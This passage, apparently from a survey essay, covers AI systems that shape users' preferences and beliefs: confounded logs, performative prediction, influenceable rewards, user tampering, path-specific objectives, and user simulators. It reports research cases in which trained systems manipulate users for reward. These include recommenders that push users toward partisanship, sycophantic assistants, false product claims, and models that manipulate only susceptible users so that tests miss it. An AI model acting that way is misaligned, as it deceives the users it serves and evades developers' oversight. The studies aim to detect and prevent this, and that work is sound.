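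Suppose half the users with this record are like Alice and open the federal article with probability 0.8, and the other half are like Bob and open it with probability 0.2. The best prediction from the record is 0.5, which matches the average but is off by 0.3 for every user. Showing the article would help tell them apart, since a click raises the probability that the user is like Alice from 0.5 to 0.8. But reading it might also get Bob interested in politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a user's interests to the model as a hidden variable, and argue that no practical redesign of the recorded state would easily remove the influence of those interests. For an assistant, the hidden variables also include the user's mood, what they believe about their colleague, and whether they slept badly.

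A log may not even reveal whether the system has changed anyone. Suppose researchers record whether each user turns to the assistant every evening, and consider two models of what they see:

- People differ from the start. Each has a fixed probability of using the assistant, spread evenly between 0 and 1 across users, and using it changes nothing.
- Everyone starts with a probability of 1/2, and use forms a habit. After k uses in n evenings, the probability of use on the next evening is (k+1)/(n+2).

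The two models assign the same probability to every possible usage log. For example, three uses in a row have probability ∫₀¹p³dp = 1/4 if people only differ from one another, and 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 if use forms a habit (a model known as Pólya's urn). Researchers therefore cannot distinguish the models from passively collected usage data, however much they have, even though the assistant causes all of the dependence in the habit model and none in the other. They can distinguish them with a small experiment in which they get a random group of users to use the assistant on the first evening. That group's average rate of use the next evening will be 2/3 if use forms a habit and 1/2 if it does not.

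### How a log can reverse an effect

Logs are also misleading when the earlier system chose its actions for reasons connected with the outcome. Suppose an assistant was more likely to comfort users who sounded lonely, and a survey asked all users about loneliness a month later. Suppose also that loneliness at the start was the only thing that affected both the choice of reply and the later outcome. The comforted users could then report more loneliness than the others, even if the comfort had helped them.

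| At the start | Reply | Users | Lonely a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | Comforting | 400 | 240 (60%) |
| Lonely | Practical | 100 | 70 (70%) |
| Not lonely | Comforting | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Not lonely | Practical | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| Everyone | Comforting | 500 | 250 (50%) |
| Everyone | Practical | 500 | 150 (30%) |

Comfort lowers the rate of loneliness by 10 percentage points in both groups. But a model that learns only from the replies and the later outcomes predicts that comfort raises the rate by 20 points, and a planner using this model would withhold comfort from everyone. Data on a million such users would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

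The mistake is in the weights. Let u be loneliness at the start, a the reply and y later loneliness. The log gives

P(y | a) = Σ P(y | a, u) P(u | a), with the sum over u,

in which 80 per cent of the comforted users were lonely to begin with, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The effect of choosing a reply for everyone requires the same weights for both replies:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(y | a, u) P(u).

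Here "do" means that someone sets the reply, so it no longer depends on the user's state. Half of all users were lonely at the start, so the adjusted rates are 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35% with comfort and 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45% without it. Randomisation gives the same answer without any record of who was lonely. If a coin flip chose each reply, each group would contain about 250 lonely and 250 other users, and about 175 of the comforted users would be lonely later, compared with 225 of the rest. (This assumes that one user's reply does not affect another user's outcome.)

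Adjustment works only if the developers recorded the right variable accurately. Suppose the log gives the wrong initial loneliness status for a random 20 per cent of users. After the developers adjust for the recorded status, comfort still appears to raise loneliness by 12 points. If the earlier system had comforted every lonely user, the log would contain no uncomforted lonely users to compare them with.

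The problem gets harder over several weeks, because a comforting reply in week one changes the user's loneliness in week two, which then influences the next reply. Simply holding week-two loneliness constant removes part of the first reply's effect, but a model that ignores it will misestimate the effect of the second. Methods for such sequences exist, but they require a good measurement of the user's state before every reply.

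*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a medical case with the same structure. A model predicted a lower pneumonia risk for patients with asthma because doctors were already treating those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the prediction to justify less aggressive care would have removed the reason for the low risk.

### Predictions that change what they predict

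A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They write D(θ) for the distribution of people's features and outcomes once a model with parameters θ is in use. Its performative risk is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

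PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Two different models could be called the best. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model best fits the data produced by deploying it, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

An example that Perdomo and colleagues give with a biased coin works equally well for quarrels. Suppose software shows a manager the predicted probability that two colleagues will quarrel this month. Let x be +1 for pairs who have quarrelled before and −1 for the others. The model predicts 1/2 + θx. The true probability is 1/2 + μx + εθx, where the last term represents the manager's reaction, for instance treating pairs with a high score with suspicion. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the results are:

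| Model | θ | Predicted risk, pairs who have quarrelled | Actual risk | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every pair | 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
| After one round of training | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

Each retraining sets θ to μ plus ε times its previous value, giving 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and approaching the stable point μ/(1−ε). The optimal model, at μ/(1−2ε), overstates the risk by almost 7 points but still has the lowest error, because a more extreme score makes the outcome itself easier to predict. It also causes more quarrels among pairs who have quarrelled before than any other model in the table. Neither stability nor optimality measures whether people are better off.

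Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point if ε < γ/β. ε limits how far the data shift when the parameters change, γ (not the discount factor) measures how strongly the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. Every stable point also lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimum, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. Stable and optimal models are therefore close when people react weakly to predictions.

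When people or institutions react strongly to predictions, retraining can cycle without ever settling. Suppose the manager steps in whenever the predicted risk is at least one half, and stepping in always prevents the quarrel. If the model predicts a quarrel, the manager prevents it, and the retrained model predicts no quarrel. The manager then leaves the pair alone, they quarrel, and the next model predicts a quarrel again. No stable point exists, although a prediction of exactly one half has the lowest performative risk. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps in response are common wherever decisions depend on a threshold.

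*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that the guarantee no longer holds if the loss lacks strong curvature or smoothness, or if people react too strongly. Neural network losses usually lack this curvature, so the theorem does not cover language models, though retraining one might still converge. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) extends the guarantee to some further cases by training on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) describes similar conditions under which several predictors, such as rival assistants used within one team, reach a joint stable point.

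For relationships, the more basic assumption that the map D stays fixed may matter more. It requires the same model to produce the same behaviour whenever someone deploys it. Colleagues who remember last year's scores, and what their manager did with them, may react differently when the same model scores them again.

### Rewards that change along the way

A person's standards for judging the system can change too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) represents this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which adds a set Θ of cognitive states to the usual states, actions and transitions. A cognitive state θ includes the person's preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate an outcome. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) describes how an action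 changes both the outside situation and the person. If θ were treated as part of the ordinary state, planning would work as before, but it would still be unclear which θ's reward function should count.

The sender of the angry message might ask the assistant for help four times. Each time, the assistant either takes the sender's side against the colleague or stays neutral. Taking their side leaves the sender aggrieved at the next request, and staying neutral leaves them calm. A calm sender rates taking their side at −1, because they want to keep the friendship, while an aggrieved sender rates it at +1. The sender always rates a neutral reply at 0.

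If the sender starts calm and the assistant takes sides every time, the calm sender's reward function gives a total of −4 and the aggrieved sender's gives +4. Adding up the ratings as they are given produces −1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 2. The candidate objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare differ in which of these evaluations count:

| Objective | What it maximises | If the sender starts calm | If the sender starts aggrieved |
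|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step as rated at the time | Take sides | Take sides |
| Final reward | Every step as rated at the end | Take sides | Take sides |
| Initial reward | Every step as rated at the start | Stay neutral | Take sides |
| Natural-shifts reward | Each step as rated by the person they would have become without the system | Stay neutral | Take sides once, then stay neutral |
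| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but preferences must develop as they would without the system | Stay neutral | Stay neutral |
| Myopic reward | The current rating only | Stay neutral | Take sides |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one reward function that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's choice | Depends on the designer's choice |
| ParetoUD | An efficient policy that no version of the person considers worse than inaction | Stay neutral | Stay neutral |

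The table treats neutral replies as inaction. Optimising the initial reward protects a calm sender but keeps an aggrieved sender aggrieved. It also doesn't necessarily prevent influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would be unhappy as one. An assistant that served his initial ambition would push him into a life he then rates at −10 per step.

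ParetoUD ("UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable") and constrained real-time reward both recommend neutrality from either starting point, which may seem best in this example. But the same numbers can describe a case where the alternative to neutrality is encouraging the sender to practise difficult conversations, which they dread at first and later come to value. Both objectives would then recommend never encouraging practice, which seems too cautious. The decision process alone therefore doesn't determine which influence is legitimate, and Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious.

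Existing systems may already pursue some of these objectives without anyone having chosen them. The 2024 paper compares the real-time objective to recommenders that learn from clicks. It compares the final objective to the usual way of training language models on human feedback, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. Both comparisons are simplified, but they fit the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update.

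### When influencing a user pays

As the first section explained, a system can earn reward by changing the user. Suppose influencing a user reduces reward by c now and adds g at every later step. Over H steps, this increases total reward if g(H−1) > c. With discounting and no final step, it increases total discounted reward if gγ/(1−γ) > c, or equivalently if γ > c/(c+g), where γ is again the discount factor.

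In the running example in Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first conspiracy post at −100 and the later ones at +100, so the total reward from influencing him becomes positive at the third step. If the gain per step is only a hundredth of the initial loss, the discounted gains fall just short of that loss at γ = 0.99 but are almost ten times as large at γ = 0.999. A discount factor high enough to give weight to effects on a relationship several weeks later is therefore also high enough to make slow influence on the user worthwhile.

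The paper proves a more general result for people who have two possible reward functions and cannot reverse a change from one to the other. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, every policy that is optimal for real-time reward over a long enough horizon causes the change.

Shortening the horizon can remove this incentive, but it can also exclude the later harms of influence from planning. Clickbait gets clicks now but reduces users' trust later, so only a planner with a long horizon has a reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues mention this as one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

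Even a learner that developers intend to be short-sighted can end up pursuing later rewards. Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A recommender can cause such a shift by changing who uses the service or what its users want. The shift can also be desirable, as when a collision warning system changes its own data by preventing crashes. An incentive is "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and "revealed" if the learner would act on it given enough capacity and training.

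They tested for hidden incentives with a game in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but a full point less in the next. A learner with γ = 0 should therefore always defect, and ordinary policy learning almost always did. Adding population-based training often led to cooperation instead. This method trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, so it favours learners whose earlier moves have raised their current scores.

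Q-learning with γ = 0 also cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last move, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the reward for cooperating in the previous round, and it attributed that reward to the current move. The learner's own behaviour caused the same kind of confounding as in the loneliness table.

In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made predictions more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The simulation assumes that people become more interested in whatever they see, so some drift was certain, but changing only the training method, not the reward, increased it. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that no learner benefited from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

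Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if its learned policy differs from the one that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations could not affect preferences. The system changes the user's responses, not its reward function, which still counts clicks correctly. Most remedies for systems that tamper with their own reward function therefore do not apply.

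In one simulation, a Q-learning recommender chose 30 political articles for each user from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The simulation assumes that articles from the opposing side make left- and right-leaning users more partisan. With a left-leaning user, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence learning the user's preferences. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which attracted few clicks but made the user more partisan, and in the second half it showed mostly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-leaning users, and it used the same strategy on users it had not been trained on.

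A crude rule that chose at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the most successful source earned similar rewards. Tampering therefore added little engagement, but repeated training still converged on it. The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can find such a strategy when the users' behaviour makes it possible, but data on real users would be needed to tell whether theirs does.

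### Ignoring some of an action's effects

One response is to let the planner pursue a good reward but give it no credit for reward it gains by changing the user. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the environment delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. Political beliefs are an example. Their method calculates the reward for an action a as if the delicate state Z had developed under a default action ā, while everything else responds to a.

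In one example, an agent is rewarded for getting an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent gets no credit for clearing the path, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because it can still respond to changes it did not set out to cause.

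The method requires designers to choose the default. They can simulate a policy they trust, estimate how the delicate state usually develops, or hold it at its present value. With the first two defaults, the method resembles the natural-shifts objective in the table. For the sender who starts calm, it would score taking sides at −1 every time, so the planner would gain nothing from creating a grievance.

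The method can also leave harm out of the system's planning. In the planning example from the previous section, the system chose the suggestion to talk only because of its effect on trust. If the designers treat trust as delicate and hold it at its present value, the system chooses the angry message for its higher immediate rating. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Showing that a state is stable remains an open problem, and trust between two colleagues in the middle of a quarrel is unlikely to be stable.

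An experiment with a version of Krueger and colleagues' news recommender showed the limit of path-specific training. The training slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but the drift continued, and even completely random recommendations caused some drift.

Experiments also generally cannot measure path-specific effects over more than one step. A trial can show how users respond to a comforting reply or a practical one, but not how someone would respond to a series of comforting replies while their mood developed as though every reply had been practical, because nobody ever experiences that combination. Calculating that effect requires a simulator or additional assumptions about how people would have behaved.

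### Whether a system can avoid influencing people

One objection is that every policy influences people, so a ban on influence seems to exclude every possible system. A news feed has to put something first, and an assistant that refuses to help with an angry message also affects what happens next. In their 2022 work on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues accept that every policy has some influence, and add that even systems trained without any long-term goal can shift preferences in undesirable ways.

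One reply focuses on incentives. Krueger and colleagues point out that giving a system no incentive to change preferences is different from giving it an incentive to preserve them. Users can still change their minds after hearing a good argument, as long as the system did not choose the argument to gain extra reward from that change. This answers the objection in principle, but it does little to protect people from a system that has no incentive to change their preferences but harms them by accident.

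The other reply is to measure influence against a baseline. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues simulated how preferences would develop under random recommendations, as an approximation to having no recommender, and penalised deviations from that. They accept that this would also flag some harmless systems. The 2024 paper compares a system with a policy of doing nothing, but notes that "nothing" can be hard to define in practice. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a similar problem for frozen models of a user's preferences, which would keep matching recommendations to old interests even if the user had independently developed new ones.

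The objection therefore rules out "no influence" as a goal, but we can still compare the influence of one policy with that of another. Choosing a baseline for that comparison is difficult, particularly for an assistant. A recommender can show random articles as a baseline, but random replies would be useless to someone who is furious with a colleague, and not replying might send them to a friend, to another assistant, or straight to the colleague.

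## Experiments with simulated users

Much of the work on long-term effects relies on a user simulator, a program that stands in for a user in training or testing, because developers can hardly test random or deliberately harmful policies on real people. With a simulator, researchers can also replay the same month under two policies and inspect the simulated user's hidden preferences at every step.

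### From purchase histories to learned users

An early example, *An MDP-Based Recommender System* (Shani, Brafman and Heckerman, 2013; journal version 2005), describes an online shop's recommendations as a Markov decision process. The state is the customer's last few purchases, the action is one recommended item, and the reward can be the shop's profit. A shop that plans ahead might recommend a video camera that the customer would buy with probability 0.5 instead of a video recorder they would buy with probability 0.6, because camera owners come back for accessories.

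To plan this way, the shop needs to know how a recommendation changes what people buy. Shani and colleagues assume that recommending an item multiplies its usual purchase probability by a constant α greater than 1, and that the probabilities of all other items shrink by a common factor β so that the total stays at 1. With α = 2, for example, if an item's probability rises from 10 to 20 per cent, the combined probability of the others falls from 90 to 80 per cent, so β is about 0.89. The researchers tested only how well their model predicts the next purchase from earlier ones, because they could not learn from old records how customers would respond to the recommendations, and commercial sites were very reluctant to compare two systems.

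Later work tried to learn more of the user's behaviour from data. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Adversarial User Model for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendation System*, train two networks against each other. One imitates the user's clicks. The other assigns a reward to each item and adjusts the rewards so that the user's real choices score higher than the imitated ones, which forces the first network to imitate better. In the standard version, the simulated user in state s picks item a from a page with probability

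exp(η r(s, a)) / Σ exp(η r(s, a′)), with the sum over all items a′ on the page.

Here s summarises the user's earlier clicks, and η sets how consistently the user picks the item with the highest reward. For this version, the adversarial training is equivalent to fitting the formula to the recorded clicks by maximum likelihood. The method infers satisfaction from choices, so it counts a click the user later regrets as satisfaction.

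The six datasets covered areas including films, music, shopping and news, and the model predicted users' choices best on four of them. On three of those four, its lead over the best rival was less than one percentage point. The researchers then trained a recommender on the simulated users. They could not run a live test, so they fitted a separate user model to 1,000 other people from a news platform and tested the recommender on that model.

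With five articles per page, a recommender that planned ahead got 0.77 clicks per page, compared with 0.71 for one that used the same user model but optimized only for the next click. A recommender without a user model needed about 100,000 interactions with the test users to do equally well. The user model greatly reduced the interactions needed, but both sets of users were models fitted to logs. SlateQ, a related method from Google, was tested live.

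### Why slow changes are hard to learn from

A user's satisfaction with a service may change much more slowly than their next click. Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, isolate this problem in a model with two kinds of recommendation. "Choc" is immediately appealing but lowers satisfaction, and "Kale" is less appealing but raises it. The user's net exposure p changes by

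pₜ₊₁ = βpₜ + 1 after Kale, and pₜ₊₁ = βpₜ − 1 after Choc,

so older recommendations count less and less. Satisfaction is s = 1/(1 + e^(−τp)), which lies between 0 and 1. Average engagement is s × μ, where μ is the appeal of the item.

In one experiment, Mladenov and colleagues set β = 0.9, τ = 0.25 and μ = 8 for Choc and 2 for Kale, and gave each response a random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. With these values, a user who starts at p = 0 and only ever sees one kind of content responds as follows:

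| Recommendation | Satisfaction, only Choc | Engagement, only Choc | Satisfaction, only Kale | Engagement, only Kale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.50 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6th | 0.26 | 2.11 | 0.74 | 1.47 |
| 11th | 0.16 | 1.31 | 0.84 | 1.67 |
| 21st | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| Long run | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 1.85 |

Kale earns more than Choc from the ninth recommendation onwards, but its total does not catch up until the 24th. Repeating two Kale and one Choc does better than either alone, settling at an average of 2.86 per step.

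A learner has to find such a policy by comparing actions, but near a good policy, choosing Choc instead of Kale at a single step barely changes the total value. Suppose the system repeats two Kale and one Choc, but once replaces the first Kale with Choc. Engagement rises by 3.95 immediately. At γ = 0.99, the discounted loss while satisfaction recovers is about 3.88, which leaves a net difference of about 0.07 out of a total value of about 284. Random variation in the responses would hide this difference. Even if the learner could compare complete histories that differed only in that one action, it would need over 20,000 of each kind before the difference was twice its standard error.

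One wrong choice has almost no effect on total reward, but a learner that cannot tell the actions apart may repeat it indefinitely, and showing only Choc yields 0.61 per step instead of 2.86. The problem gets worse because the system has to estimate satisfaction. When Mladenov and colleagues added noise to the satisfaction level, the learned values of Choc and Kale became practically indistinguishable except at the highest satisfaction levels.

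The main remedy is to make the system repeat each action for k steps, so that small differences add up before the learner compares them. Repeating actions for three or five steps improved performance by up to nearly a factor of two at γ = 0.99. An artificial penalty for switching actions helped less, and setting it too high gave worse results than having no penalty.

Repetition also prevents the system from reacting to sudden changes. If the value of the best action changes by at most L per step, the loss is at most 2kL/(1−γ), so the method suits states that change slowly. The equivalent for an assistant would be to compare several weeks of one style of reply with several weeks of another, since the effect of one reply may be too small to measure.

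### Penalising a preference shift

In the Choc-Kale model, the recommendations that harm the user eventually reduce engagement too. The 2022 experiments by Carroll and colleagues cover the case where changing the user increases engagement. Each simulated user's preference is a direction on a circle, as is each item, and engagement is highest when the two directions match. Preferences start near 130 degrees and tend to settle near either 80 or 270 degrees. Under random recommendations, most drift towards 80 degrees. But users near 270 degrees choose more consistently, so their picks produce more engagement, and a recommender can increase engagement by moving users there.

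The user model, described in the first section, learns here from 7,500 recorded sequences of ten picks. It outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preference, and the assumed choice rule turns this into a prediction of the next pick. Training brings the prediction closer to the actual pick. The choice rule uses the same exponential formula as the adversarial model, with an extra term for how common each kind of item is in the list.

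To estimate the natural course of preferences under random recommendations, the researchers first infer where they started and then project them forward. The penalised recommender earns three scores for each pick, with equal weight. They measure how well the item suits the user's present preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. With exact knowledge of how the simulated users change, the average totals were:

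| Scored by the user's | Next pick only, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Next pick only, with penalty | Long horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement, but it changed users' preferences so much that their choices no longer suited the preferences they had started with. The formal results predict this incentive. The penalty largely removed the effect, but it also reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company might consider it large. The penalised recommender's higher sum is unsurprising, since its training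 maximised that sum. The better evidence is that its users' preferences visibly stayed closer to their natural course.

On a real platform, nobody knows exactly how users change. When the researchers trained both long-horizon recommenders on the learned user model instead, the true sums were 15.5 with the penalty and 3.4 without it. The learned model estimated 15.2 and 7.2, which ranked the two correctly but gave the harmful recommender more than twice its true score. Planners that search an imperfect world model also tend to overestimate how well their plans will do.

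The training data were also favourable. For half of the recorded sequences, the simulated platform showed evenly mixed content 80 per cent of the time, so the network had many examples close to the random baseline. Few real platforms are likely to have such records.

The method depends on the assumed choice rule, because preferences cannot be inferred from picks alone. Suppose a user picks politics over sport 73 per cent of the time. Under the exponential rule, this fits a preference gap of 1 with a consistency of 1 as well as it fits a gap of 0.25 with a consistency of 4. If the same user later picks politics 98 per cent of the time, their preference may have shifted to become four times as strong, or it may be unchanged and the user four times as consistent, for example because a new layout prevents accidental taps.

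When Carroll and colleagues tested a moderately wrong choice rule, the estimates remained close to the best achievable, but larger errors in the rule made them worse. A wrong rule also tended to predict new picks less accurately. Developers can therefore compare rules by how well they predict new picks, but they cannot use this method to distinguish two rules that predict the same picks.

### Feedback after a simulated outcome

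An assistant usually gets its rating before the user has acted on the advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that such a rating depends on the outcome the user expects, and that the advice can make the user too optimistic. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the evaluator rates the assistant only after a simulated user has acted on the advice and a language model, serving as the world model, has generated the outcome. The developers can keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so that the assistant cannot improve the simulated outcome by sounding confident. An inaccurate world model still leads to inaccurate feedback, but it does not reward the assistant for misleading the user.

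In the main experiments, a shop assistant sees all the details of three products, while the customer has to ask about them. The true utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks a feature the customer needs. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying 500 when the cheapest suitable one costs 400 gives 0.8. The small language models Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B served as the assistants, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B served as the customer, the evaluator and the world model. For each kind of advice, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation.

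With immediate feedback, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose during training while their true utility fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had the required 8K resolution, although neither did. With feedback after the simulated outcome, satisfaction and utility rose together.

Liang and colleagues then tested the trained assistants with 200 people. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten participants used one assistant and ten used the other.

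| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost the same until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss a large difference in outcomes, and that training on simulated outcomes can benefit real people. But the participants role-played a shopper with a set requirement and chose among prepared questions and answers. The outcome was also easy to determine, because a product either has the feature or lacks it. To use the method for the angry message from the earlier sections, the world model would have to predict how a colleague reacts, which this study didn't test.

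Williams and colleagues (2024) found a related problem when they trained language models directly on feedback from simulated users. The models could learn to manipulate users into giving good ratings. They could also learn to manipulate only the users on whom it worked, while behaving normally with everyone else. A developer who tests such a model on typical users could therefore miss the manipulation.

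### Planning over a client's state

Hindsight simulation takes place during training. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Know You Before You Speak*, present a system called PUMA that plans during the conversation itself. They test it in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. The client's hidden state is one of three stages: not yet considering a change, considering it, or preparing for it. After each message, PUMA updates its probabilities for the stages and predicts the effect of each possible counselling move. It then chooses the move a with the lowest score

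G(a) = E[uncertainty about the client's next stage] + E[−log p(next reply)],

where p is higher for replies that the designers want to hear. For example, suppose an open question would leave an uncertainty of 0.5 and lead to a reply with p = 0.2, while a piece of advice would leave 0.9 and lead to a reply with p = 0.25. The question scores 0.5 + 1.61 = 2.11 and the advice 0.9 + 1.39 = 2.29, so PUMA asks the question, although the advice would lead to a slightly more welcome reply. The calculation looks only one turn ahead.

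Luo and colleagues built a client simulator from a dataset of 38 client profiles with counselling sessions, and tested PUMA on simulated clients who start in the first stage. When all systems ran on the language model Qwen3-8B, 76 per cent of the clients reached the preparation stage with PUMA, compared with 52 per cent for the best of five rivals. On Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 83 and 59 per cent. Removing both the world model and the scoring of moves reduced PUMA's result on Qwen3-8B to 55 per cent, so planning seems to account for most of its lead over the rivals.

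However, the test suits PUMA unusually well. The simulator drives each client's behaviour with a stored stage that it updates after every reply, and PUMA uses the same three stages as its hidden state for planning. A real client's readiness may not fit three stages. On recorded sessions, PUMA identified the current stage in 69 per cent of 427 turns, only slightly more than the 67 per cent for a language model with a long prompt.

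The quality ratings are also hard to interpret. The judge, a language model, gave the Qwen3-8B version of PUMA an average of 4.37 and the human reference replies 3.85. PUMA may counsel better than people do, but the gap could equally reflect the judge's bias toward text that resembles its own.

PUMA also depends on its designers to choose the goal. At the start, the client is not considering the change that the system works towards. Most people would probably accept this when the goal is giving up smoking, but the same calculation would work for any goal.

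### How closely simulated users resemble people

Results from simulated users apply to people only if the simulation is accurate in the relevant respects. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a customer asks an AI agent for help with tasks such as changing a flight booking or returning a purchase. A language model normally plays the customer, but they had 451 people play the role in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. Three separate groups of people did the same tasks, which shows how much people differ from one another.

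For each behaviour, the study compares its frequency among simulated users, M, with its frequency among people, H. The score is 100 × 2 min(M, H)/(M + H). For example, if people expressed annoyance in 20 per cent of conversations and a simulator did so in 5 per cent, the score would be 40. The overall index averages the scores for four groups of behaviours with two other measures: how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's, and how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its success rate with people.

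The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and people scored 92.7 when the researchers compared the three groups with one another. Scores differ considerably between parts of the index. The last column gives the best result among the 16 simulators in the study's main comparison, and a different simulator achieved it in almost every row.

| Measure | People compared with people | Best simulator |
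|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 60.8 |
| How users give information | 97.9 | 88.9 |
| Requests for clarification | 88.0 | 83.1 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 78.3 |
| Average gap in success rates (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.096 |

The simulated customers were too cooperative and too similar to one another. They gave all their information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else instead of objecting as a person would have. The agent therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people, and the simulated customers rated it too favourably. Four models trained specifically to imitate users scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below most of the general-purpose models. More capable models were not reliably better simulators either, except within the GPT series, so newer models will not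 necessarily close the gap.

Overly cooperative simulated users are a serious problem for studying conflict. A simulated sender who readily accepts the suggestion to talk to a colleague would make that suggestion look better than it is. The gap between simulated and real users may be larger than measured, because the human participants were also playing a role. Someone who has really missed a flight is probably less patient than a paid participant pretending to have missed one.

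SimulatorArena, a 2025 benchmark, gave a more favourable result. According to Zhou and colleagues, it found that simulators agree better with human evaluations when they receive a profile of the user they are imitating. The two findings are compatible, because a simulator can rank assistants as people do without behaving realistically. For example, if people rate three assistants 2.0, 3.0 and 3.5 and a simulator rates them 3.5, 4.2 and 4.5, the rankings are identical, although the simulator's ratings are more than a point too high on average. The settings also differ, since earlier studies mostly looked at chat or single replies, while τ-bench involves an agent that changes bookings and orders.

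Google has used a different standard, checking a simulator against live tests on YouTube. Such tests show whether the simulator predicts what happens when a platform changes, with users who are not playing a role.

The standard a simulator must meet depends on its use. Ratings that are uniformly too high don't affect a choice between two replies, but a simulated user that reacts realistically to kindness and never takes offence could lead to the wrong choice. Estimating how many users a system will harm also requires accurate absolute ratings.

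The studies with language models also cover very little time. The conversations with PUMA lasted about 12 turns on average, the shopping study followed one purchase, and each τ-bench task is a single request to customer service. Mladenov and colleagues tested their policies over 1,000 steps, but they themselves wrote the rule for how satisfaction changes. A simulator could match people closely in all these conversations and still be wrong about who comes back a month later, what mood they are in, and whether they have spoken to their colleague in the meantime.

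## Experiments with models that predict how a conversation partner will react

The simulators in the previous section simulate the person who uses the assistant. But how the colleague reacts to the angry message also affects whether the colleague and the sender still get on a month later. A social world model predicts such reactions, and a system can consult it before choosing what to write.

### Other people as part of the state

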